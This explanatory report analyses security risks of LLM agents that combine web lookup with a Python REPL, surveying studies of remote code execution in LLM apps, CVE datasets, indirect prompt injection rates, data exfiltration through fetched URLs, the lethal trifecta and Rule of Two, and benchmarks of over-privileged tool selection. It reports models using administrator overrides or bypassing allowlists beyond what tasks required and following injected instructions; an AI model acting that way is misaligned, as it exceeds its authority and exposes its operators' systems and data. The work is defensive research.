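Across 11 frameworks, they found 51 chains and 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. The framework developers confirmed 17, and the work led to 13 CVEs. The count of 20 somewhat overstates the number of separate defects, because LangChain's CSV agent and its two kinds of data-frame agent count as three vulnerabilities but share one CVE. Auto-GPT had two chains but no vulnerabilities, because it ran the code in isolated containers. The chains averaged between two and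 six steps in each framework, so a harmless-looking function was usually only a few steps from `exec`.

The researchers then tested 51 working web apps, which they chose in two ways. For apps with public source code, they searched GitHub and found 453 projects that used at least one of six functions they knew to be vulnerable. They extracted web addresses from the projects' documentation, kept those that led to a running app, and dropped apps that were broken, were closed to the public or didn't use the vulnerable functions. For apps without public code, they took keywords from the descriptions of the first group and searched app directories and social media for similar products. They discarded apps that required payment or complicated registration.

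| | Apps with public code | Apps without public code |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at the start | 453 projects | 136 apps |
| Apps tested | 24 | 27 |
| Apps successfully attacked | 14 (58.3%) | 3 (11.1%) |

Of the 17 successful attacks, 16 achieved remote code execution and one reached only a database. In 14 apps, the researchers could have taken full control of the server, and in four they could get root rights, or unlimited control of the machine. Two of those four apps were already running as root, so the code inherited root rights.

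The overall result, 16 of 51 or 31%, is not an estimate of how many LLM apps are open to remote code execution, because the study chose the first group of apps for containing a vulnerable function and the second for resembling the first. The total also depends on the share of apps with public code, even if the success rate within each group stays the same. If that share is *w*, the expected rate of successful attacks of any kind is 0.583*w* + 0.111(1 − *w*). This gives 33% with the study's own mix, 16% with 10% public-code apps, and 54% with 90%.

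A failed attack does not always mean that an app is safe. Of the 34 apps that withstood the tests, 13 malfunctioned, 10 didn't run code at all, and three restricted what users could type. The attacks on another six failed for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Only two apps had real protection, because they ran the generated code in the user's own browser instead of on the server.

For someone with a REPL, a more useful figure is how many of the apps that appeared to execute code were vulnerable. In an earlier step, the researchers asked each app for results that a model can't produce without running code, such as the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a random string. Twenty apps passed, and attacks succeeded against 16 of them, though the sample is small. In all these tests, the attacker was a user typing into the app.

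### What two 2026 datasets add

Two newer studies classify published vulnerabilities instead of attacking apps. Both use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaw types.

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories that were published between January 2025 and January 2026 and contained terms such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain". The most common weakness was code injection, in which a program runs outside input as code, with 24 cases. Command injection, the equivalent for operating-system commands, appeared 22 times under one CWE number and 19 times under a closely related one. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from a stored file and runs code that an attacker has hidden in it, also appeared 22 times.

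All of these weaknesses are much older than language models, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding error. But they argue that the standard categories are incomplete, because an advisory can record code injection without showing that the code came from a model. GitHub's format has no field for this, so two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, using OWASP's 2025 list. Supply-chain risk applied to 44, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18.

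The 100 advisories came from a pool of 260 about software that is, or may be, related to LLMs. From a random sample of this size, the estimated share of the whole pool with excessive agency is roughly 14% to 26%, before allowing for labelling mistakes. Eight of the 20 advisories with excessive agency also involved improper output handling, so the two OWASP entries are hard to separate in real cases as well as in theory. Excessive agency appeared with code injection three times, and with the two command-injection weaknesses eight and five times. In this sample, excessive agency typically involved a tool that passed text to an operating-system shell, and less often a Python interpreter.

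In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked the stricter question of whether an attack has to go through a model. They searched three vulnerability databases for the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays rewards for finding flaws in AI software, and had 2,888 records after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then reconstructed how each attack works and judged that 2,772 of the records had nothing to do with language models.

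That left 116 vulnerabilities, which make up a dataset named LiLCVE. In 75 of them, the flaw is in LLM-related software but an attacker can exploit it without involving a model, for example by getting someone to load a malicious file. In the other 41, the model's own output or decision is a necessary step. Ma and colleagues sort these 41 by what the software does with the output:

| What happens to the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
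|---|---|
| The software runs it as code or as an expression | 20 |
| The software runs it as a database query | 7 |
| It selects a tool or supplies a tool's inputs | 7 |
| The software displays it unsafely, for example as a web page | 4 |
| The software parses it or passes it on unsafely | 3 |

Running generated code is by far the largest group, and the LangChain calculator is one of the paper's examples of an attack through generated content. Four injection weaknesses, including code injection, account for 65.9% of the 41, and 51.2% of the 41 are rated critical. The share rated critical may partly reflect what people choose to report, since researchers have more reason to write up serious flaws than trivial ones.

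Ma and colleagues also found that the developers' median repair changed 43 lines of code when the model was a necessary part of the attack, and 14 lines when it was not. They then had coding agents attempt the repairs, and counted a repair as correct only if it blocked the attack and kept the software working. The best of 20 combinations of agent and model fixed 15 of the 20 flaws that involved running generated code, but no combination fixed more than two of the seven that involved tool selection. Ma and colleagues suggest that generated-code flaws are easier to fix because the dangerous call, such as `exec`, is in one visible place. This should also help developers check tools by hand.

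The two studies are compatible, but they selected their cases differently. Shifat and colleagues began with advisories that contain LLM terms and asked which risks each one involves. Ma and colleagues began with a wide range of AI software and kept only the cases with a clear connection to language models. They excluded doubtful cases, so their group of 41 is probably too small. They also relied on Huntr's list, which leaves out other software, while Shifat and colleagues' GitHub study may miss relevant advisories that contain none of its keywords. Both studies depend on human judgment about how an attack works, although in each study several people labelled the same cases independently before comparing results.

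### Flaws without a CVE

Both datasets contain only flaws that somebody reported and a database accepted, and projects differ on what they will accept. The security company HiddenLayer reported a flaw in LlamaIndex, another framework for LLM apps. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024), the project replied that code in its experimental package is exempt from CVEs because the risk is already known, and that it tells users to take precautions before using such code in production. By contrast, researchers at Palo Alto Networks describe vulnerabilities in LangChain's experimental package alongside those in the main one. The frameworks' counts can therefore differ even when their code behaves similarly.

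LlamaIndex has a reasonable case, because a CVE is supposed to identify a defect and a documented feature isn't one. But a developer who relies on a vulnerability scanner may never see the documentation, especially if another package installed the experimental code.

Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes a security review of an LLM application for the organisation. While reviewing the application's design, the reviewers noticed that one component generated and executed data-frame code, which a user's question could influence. They didn't have the source code, so they quickly searched the popular CVE databases and found nothing on the first page of results.

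## What changes when the same agent reads the web

A web lookup tool gives the model pages written by strangers and sends out queries and URLs that the model writes. If the agent also has an unconfined Python REPL, someone who controls a page it reads may be able to run code on the company's server and receive the results.

The model should follow the developer's instructions and treat Norrvik's annual reports only as information, but it receives both in one sequence of text, with no technical barrier between them.

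Reading the web also sends data out, which is easier to overlook. `fetch_page` sends an address to the server that hosts the page, whose owner can record it. A web address can contain almost any text after the name of the site, so a request for a page can also deliver a message. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make a web request can pass stolen information to an attacker. A search query carries less of this risk because it goes to the search company, where an attacker would not normally see it.

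### Indirect prompt injection

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions can come from a public web page, an email or a code repository.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on test applications they built. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, and it followed instructions there that the user couldn't see. They reported examples rather than success rates, and the products they tested have changed a lot since.

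Their comparison with running code is still useful. If a model follows whatever text it retrieves, reading an untrusted page is much like executing an untrusted program. With a REPL the comparison becomes literal, because the model can turn a sentence on a page into Python and the agent program will run it.

### How common such pages are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches to exclude pages that only discuss the subject. Among 1.2 billion web addresses, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

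That is about eight pages in every million, so an assistant that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would meet roughly three such pages a year. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can try to get a page to the top of the results for a particular search. Injections were also more common on sites ranked below 100,000, where a small supplier's website would probably be, than on the 10,000 most popular sites.

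The count is a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages. An archive can't contain pages that a site shows only to certain AI agents, and it contains little from behind login screens.

Most of the injections have nothing to do with breaking into a server. With two further sources, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections to classify, some of which had several aims:

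| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

The disruptive group includes 157 injections with commands for a database or an operating system. An assistant with a REPL could run these commands, but one with only a calculator could not.

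Google also scanned Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, attempts at search promotion and efforts to keep AI agents away. A few pages aimed to steal data, and several contained commands meant to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to succeed. But malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated. A three-month comparison is weak evidence of a lasting trend, but the forecast is plausible because more capable agents are more valuable targets.

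### How often models follow the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They gave 13 models 100 pages to summarise, each in four formats, and checked all 5,200 results by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, 1.1% when given HTML, and 0.2% when given the server's complete raw response. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, 8.0%.

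Khodayari and colleagues think HTML helps because it shows the model which text is hidden from human readers. A `fetch_page` tool that strips pages to plain text would therefore remove a useful warning.

Long inputs also made some models fail altogether, in 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw ones. Excluding those runs, the rates would be about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below the rate for plain text. But the failures were most common among small models, which were also the easiest to fool, so excluding the failed runs may not fully correct for their effect. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

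These were ordinary injections in an artificial task without tools. Skilled attackers with a particular target do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a prize competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

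Of all attempts, 3.2% succeeded. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Both percentages describe the same 8,648 successful attacks, so a success rate means little without its denominator.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas an attacker writing a web page usually has to guess. The requirement that attacks be concealed lowers the count, because it excludes attacks that did harm but were visible to the user. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection.

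Cheaper models are often much weaker against injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 41.9%, and only 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's score on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an injection can spoil the work even when it fails to take over the agent. A company that picks a small model for its research assistant to save money should look at results for that model, not for the developer's best one.

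The best models have improved considerably at resisting attacks. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. Opus 5 also beat Mythos 5, whose result Anthropic had called the best yet on the benchmark.

In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of no successes in 129 independent scenarios.

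Safeguards outside the model can also affect such results. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent about 31% of the time before the safeguards engaged. A developer who builds their own agent with the same model may not have those safeguards.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat and 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The 75-fold gap is only a rough guide to how much the route of an attack matters, because the attacks in the two tests may differ in quality. Still, a low failure rate on chat attacks is weak evidence that a research assistant can safely read the web.

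Published figures don't allow a fair ranking of developers. According to VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 based on known attacks, and Google published no injection result for Gemini 3.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can publish many pages, and each visit by an agent is another chance at prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

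If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so some targets must be much harder than others, and repeating an attack on a hard target adds little. Even so, the measured 63% for a hundred attempts is far too high for a server that holds customer records.

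Willison (2026) discusses one assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts and concludes that training seems to make these attacks much harder. If the attempts were independent, zero successes puts the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers like the ones who tried. Willison still advises against production systems in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

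Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says that indirect prompt injection requires ongoing work. The chance that any one page successfully attacks a well-defended model is now small, but nobody can promise that it is zero. If an attack succeeds, the damage it can do depends on the agent's tools.

### Why the combination is worse than its parts

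An agent's authority is the union of its tools' authority. If A(*t*) is everything that tool *t* can read, change or contact, then for the research assistant:

A(agent) = A(`search`) ∪ A(`fetch_page`) ∪ A(`calculator`) ∪ A(`python_repl`)

With an unconfined REPL, the agent's authority is A(`python_repl`), because Python code can already query a search engine, download a page and do arithmetic. The other three tools add convenience but almost no authority.

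A limit on one tool works only if no other tool can do the same thing. Suppose the developer restricts `fetch_page` to a list of trusted websites. This works if the assistant's only other tool is a calculator. But if the assistant also has a REPL with open network access, it can bypass the restriction by running code that contacts any site.

This can happen without an attack. If `fetch_page` refused to open Norrvik's report, a model trying to answer the question might reasonably download it with Python instead. The developer would see a correct answer and might never notice that the model had bypassed the list.

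The union of the tools' separate abilities also leaves out what the agent can do by combining them. Stealing data requires reading something private and sending it away, and different tools can perform these steps. A REPL without network access can open a confidential file but can't send it. Its output goes into the model's context, though, and the model can put anything in its context into a page address. If the model passes that address to `fetch_page`, the tool can send the file's contents to a stranger's server, even though it can't open the file itself.

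If *r* of an agent's tools can read private data and *s* can send data out, there are *r* × *s* ways to pair a reading tool with a sending tool. An agent with three reading tools and two sending tools has six such pairs. Adding another sending tool creates three more, even if the developer reviewed that tool by itself and found it harmless.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority can trick it into using that authority. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) applies the term to models that carry an attacker's influence into tools. The paper finds that the model usually doesn't create the underlying vulnerability, but provides a new route to it.

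### Four versions of the research assistant

The table compares four tool sets for the research assistant. "Web lookup" means `search` and `fetch_page` together, and `fetch_page` can open any address. The calculator accepts only arithmetic. The REPL can access the same files and keys as the server account.

| Tool set | How a hostile page could reach the model | Worst that the page could cause |
|---|---|---|
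| Web lookup and calculator | In search results or as a fetched page | A false answer, and disclosure of the conversation or of internal web pages that the server can open |
| REPL alone, with network access | Only if the model's code downloads it or a user pastes it in | The same as in the last row |
| Web lookup and REPL without network access | In search results or as a fetched page | Changed or deleted files, and disclosure of files and keys through `fetch_page` |
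| Web lookup and REPL with network access | In search results, as a fetched page or through the model's code | Remote code execution under the server account, with large-scale theft and access to any internal system that trusts the server |

`fetch_page` runs on the company's server, so it may be able to open internal web pages that a stranger can't reach from outside. This is an old type of flaw called server-side request forgery. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application around it and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. The attacks succeeded much more easily on some models than on others.

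A REPL can expose an agent to hostile web pages even if the agent has no tool with "search" or "fetch" in its name. In ordinary use the risk is smaller than with separate web tools, because the model has to write code to download a page, but the worst outcome is just as bad.

Cutting the REPL's network access helps more than it might seem from the third row. All outgoing data then has to go through `fetch_page`, where the agent program can record it. For example, if the agent stops after 20 rounds and an address can hold 2,000 characters, at most 40,000 characters can leave in one conversation. That is more than enough for the server's keys but not for a large customer database. A REPL with network access could send the whole database in a single call.

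The calculator version is enough to answer the Norrvik question, so the other three versions add abilities that the question doesn't require and that increase the harm possible in the worst case.

### A disclosed case

In 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment where the Gemini model works on a user's code (Willison, 2025, *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*). Text on a web page posing as an integration guide got Gemini to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. Gemini then sent them out by having a browser subagent, a second agent under its direction, visit a malicious site.

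The attacked system was much like the third version of the research assistant, because one part could read the private files and another could contact the outside world. The user had only wanted help from a guide on the web.

Willison's 2025 essay on the trifecta lists many other products from which researchers found ways to steal data through injected instructions, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. This prevents the theft, but the model can still follow a stranger's instructions.

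Blocking the ways data can leave is practical when a product has only a few known ones, such as images that load from outside addresses. A REPL with open network access can send data out by any method Python has for making a connection, so the equivalent fix is to restrict network access. A developer who has assembled an agent from separate tools has no vendor to do this for them. Willison gives the example of a GitHub connector that could read public comments and private projects and also publish changes, so a single tool was enough for the whole attack.

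### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. It checks whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three, and that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding this combination.

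Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, for instance a person who approves its actions. Applied to the four tool sets, the two rules give these results:

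| Tool set | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Web lookup and calculator | Incomplete, if the agent can reach nothing private | Passes with A and C, on the same condition |
| REPL alone, with network access | Incomplete by the tools' names, complete by their authority | Passes with B and C by the tools' names, fails by their authority |
| Web lookup and REPL without network access | Complete, because `fetch_page` can send data | Fails |
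| Web lookup and REPL with network access | Complete | Fails |

An agent whose only tool is an unconfined Python REPL can still do everything the two rules cover, including reading the web. A developer who checks the list of tools would find none for reading the web and would wrongly pass the agent. The rules therefore depend on the developer knowing what each tool has the authority to do.

The trifecta does not cover damage other than theft. Suppose that in the third version, `fetch_page` could open only addresses that came from the search tool, and that this left no way to send data out. The trifecta would then be incomplete, but a hostile page could still cause the REPL to delete the company's files. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this gap and credits Meta's Rule of Two with filling it by also covering changes of state. The Rule of Two would still reject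 this version.

Willison also found a gap in Meta's rule. Its original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", but an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B could change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a locked-down test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

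Ayzenberg's answer works for the company's own files, but it defines danger by what matters to the user. A REPL in an empty sandbox with open network access would satisfy the rule and could still send spam or unwanted traffic to other people. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't address.

Even the approved version with a calculator can leak private data. One of Meta's examples is a web research assistant with properties A and C. Meta would limit its access to private information "beyond the initial prompt". But if an employee asks about Norrvik and mentions that their company secretly plans to buy it, the prompt itself contains private data, and the assistant has all three properties. Meta advises telling users how the agent might share their data, which leaves employees to judge what they can safely type.

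Both rules can also be too strict, because they depend on whether an agent has each property, not on the degree to which it does. An assistant might read the web, consult one mildly confidential price list and save charts in one folder. Read literally, the Rule of Two would require supervision because the assistant has all three properties, although a hostile page could do little worse than spoil a chart or leak a price through a page request. A developer could reasonably accept that risk for a price list but not for medical records.

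The order of the agent's actions also matters. A page can cause theft only if the agent reads it first, then obtains private data, and then sends that data out. Meta therefore allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The agent could first research on the web without private access, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An employee could use this arrangement to compare Norrvik's public revenue with the company's own confidential sales.

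The switch is harder to make with a REPL. Instructions from a hostile page stay in the model's context, so after the switch they could still affect the answer, or cause the REPL to alter internal files if it can write to them. Turning off communication does not remove property C, because C also includes changing state.

Meta treats a new session with a fresh context window as a clean start. The model does start clean, but its tools may keep state from earlier sessions. If sessions share a REPL, code run in a session that read the web could leave a variable or a file for a later session that handles private data. Each session might have only two of the three properties, but the shared REPL would connect the sessions. To follow the rule, the developer would have to give each session a new interpreter and clean storage as well as a fresh context window.

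## Whether the fault lies in the tools or in the model

A company that wants a safer research assistant can change the assistant's tools or its model. The tools mostly determine how much harm a bad action can do, and the model mostly determines how often bad actions happen. Changing the tools is usually more dependable when they can do far more than the task needs, such as a Python REPL used only for arithmetic. It helps less when the task requires dangerous access, and hardly at all when the harm comes from someone believing a wrong answer.

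### The same mistake with different tools

The table shows what three bad model outputs would do in the Norrvik example if only the tool receiving them changed.

| Bad output from the model | Calculator that accepts only arithmetic | REPL in an empty sandbox with no network | REPL under the server account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that divides the growth by the 2024 revenue instead of the 2020 revenue | A wrong answer, 37.5% instead of 60% | The same wrong answer | The same wrong answer |
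| Code that deletes a folder | An error message | Loss of temporary files | Loss of company files |
| Code that sends the server's keys to a stranger | An error message | An error message, because the sandbox has no keys and no connection | A compromised server |

In the last two rows, the model's choice is equally bad in every column, and only the tool determines whether it leads to an error message or a disaster. The reason for the bad output doesn't matter, as in OWASP's definition of excessive agency.

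The first row is different. The formula is valid arithmetic, so all three tools calculate it correctly and return the wrong growth rate.

### The same tools with different models

The opposing argument, that the fault lies in the model, is based on tests that keep the tools fixed and change the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, a benchmark named ToolPrivBench. Given identical tools, the small open model Qwen3-8B used a more powerful tool than it needed in 64.9% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Prompt injection tests also show large differences between models.

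The two arguments are about different parts of the same sum. If an agent could take several harmful actions, the expected harm from one task is

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

where each p is the probability of an action and each h is the harm it would do. A better model lowers the probabilities. A narrower tool lowers the harms, and removes some actions from the sum altogether.

For example, an assistant might answer 50,000 questions a year and produce a seriously bad tool call once in 10,000 questions, or five times a year. These calls cause five errors or wrong answers with the calculator, but the company could lose its customer database to any of them if the tool is an unconfined REPL. A model ten times more reliable would make one bad call every two years, which may still be too many for a server that holds such a database.

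In theory, reducing p tenfold is worth as much as reducing h tenfold, but the developer knows h much better. They can check which files an account can open and which addresses it can contact, but they can only estimate p from tests, and it may change with the next version of the model. An attacker can also raise p by searching for a web page that works, but no web page can give a calculator access to files. These differences are the best reason to fix the tools first.

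The division between tool faults and model faults isn't perfect, because an unreliable tool can make a model more likely to use a dangerous tool instead, and a skilled model can do more harm than a weak one with the same network connection.

### What ToolPrivBench measures

Yang and colleagues study "over-privileged tool selection", where "privilege" means roughly the authority a tool carries. An agent's choice of tool is over-privileged if another tool with lower privilege could complete the task and the agent hasn't yet ruled that tool out.

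By this definition, the research assistant's use of Python to compute a fourth root was over-privileged if its calculator accepts powers. The answer was correct and nothing was damaged, so a test that checked only answers would have missed this.

Each of the benchmark's 544 scenarios pairs a task with six simulated tools, three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege. In one, the user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The lower-privilege tools use the normal registration process, while the higher-privilege tools include an administrator's override and a direct change to the database. Each tool can complete the task alone, so a model that picks a higher-privilege one didn't need it. Two language models and then two human annotators checked that this was true of every scenario.

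The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools work the first time. An agent that retries can therefore always finish without the higher-privilege tools.

Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models most often chose tools that gave administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and least often chose tools that affected more people or systems than the user asked about.

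Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent did 50 such tasks a day and each had an independent 2.6% chance of over-privileged selection, the chance of at least one case per day would be 1 − 0.974⁵⁰, or about 73%. The rate is probably lower in real tasks, because their tools don't all fail on the first call.

The benchmark dates from June 2026, and newer models have since replaced many of those it tested. By October, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The results are therefore good evidence that models differ, but they are of little use for choosing one now.

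The benchmark also supports the view that the fault lies in the tools. A developer could have reduced every model's rate to zero by removing the three stronger tools, and the agent could still have completed every task. This works only if the developer knows the agent will never need those tools for anything else.

### How models react when a tool fails

GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool in 53 scenarios. It did so immediately in only five of them, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make models lose confidence in the lower-privilege tools.

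In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models. They also ran three small models with no errors. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with at least 56.6% with errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and at least 63.4%. Errors didn't change how often Llama-3.1-8B used a stronger tool, and it often reacted to them by calling a tool that didn't exist.

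A narrow tool also has to be reliable. If the research assistant's calculator often times out or rejects exponents, the model may well start using the REPL for everything. Fixing the calculator would make bad actions less likely without changing the model.

Parkinson and colleagues also noticed that the benchmark's main measure misses many cases. It doesn't count the use of a stronger tool if the agent has already tried all three weaker ones, even though each of them would have worked on a second call. By the main measure, Kimi K2.5 escalated in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.5% and 7.9%. The models still differ greatly, but some use stronger tools much more often than the main measure shows.

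A model with a low rate can also leave much of its work unfinished. Claude completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many companies would prefer this safe failure to an unauthorised override, but a second attempt would have been just as safe and would have finished the job.

### Can instructions, labels or training fix it?

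Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little for its choice of tools. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, an existing method of this kind, on two small models:

| Model | Score on harmful tasks, before and after | Over-privileged selection, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Both models became much less willing to do harmful tasks, but one became more likely to use excessive privilege. This isn't very surprising, because refusal training teaches a model to recognise bad requests, and a request to enrol a student is legitimate whichever tool the model uses.

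A simpler approach is to tell the model to use the least privilege it needs and to retry a failed tool before trying a stronger one. Yang and colleagues found that this helped, but less as failures accumulated. Parkinson and colleagues found that the same instruction had a large effect on some models. For example, premature use of stronger tools by Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 63.4% to 21.3%.

They mainly wanted to know whether it helps to show the model how powerful each tool is. They added a short label to every tool description, giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They compared five conditions: no help, the instruction, the labels, the instruction and labels together, and an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time.

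The privilege labels reduced premature use of stronger tools on seven of the eight models, by between 3.3 and 19.3 percentage points. The irrelevant labels didn't reduce it on any model, so the models must have responded to the content of the privilege labels and not just to the extra text. However, the labels mostly just delayed the use of stronger tools. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of premature use fell by 19.3 points, but the share of scenarios in which it tried all three weaker tools once and then used a stronger one rose by 15.1 points.

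The labels worked better together with the instruction:

| Model | Used a stronger tool at any point: no help → both | Finished without a stronger tool: no help → both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

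These are useful gains for a few lines of text. But on five of the eight models, the agent finished fewer than a third of the tasks without a stronger tool, even in the best condition. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone led to more safe completions than the instruction with labels.

A label for a Python REPL would have to describe the particular installation, because the right cost might be 2 in an empty sandbox and 9 on a server with customer records. The label also has to come from a source that an attacker can't edit. It doesn't have to be exact, since most of the effect remained when Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, although they tried this in only 100 scenarios.

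A third option is to train models to use less privilege. Yang and colleagues gave three small Qwen3 models worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. An attempt scored 1 if the model finished the task with only lower-privilege tools, and −1 if it used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged selection fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and all three models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on general tests. The training scenarios had the same design as the benchmark, including the temporary errors, so the models may have partly learned to retry after errors rather than to prefer weaker tools in general.

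Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tried a broader kind of training in August 2026. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use a command line and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Their system scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

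- changing data
- running code
- contacting anything outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting a wide area
- leaving lasting changes

Each task needs a certain level of each kind of authority, and only authority above that level counts as excess. If a task needs 0.3 for running code and 0 for secrets, and the agent has 0.3 for running code and 0.6 for secrets, the excess is 0 for running code and 0.6 for secrets.

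This approach suits a REPL better than ToolPrivBench does, because two calls to the same Python tool can use very different amounts of authority. The system examines both the proposed action and its effects, and it records attempts that a safeguard blocks, so the model's tendency to overreach can be seen even when the outcome is harmless.

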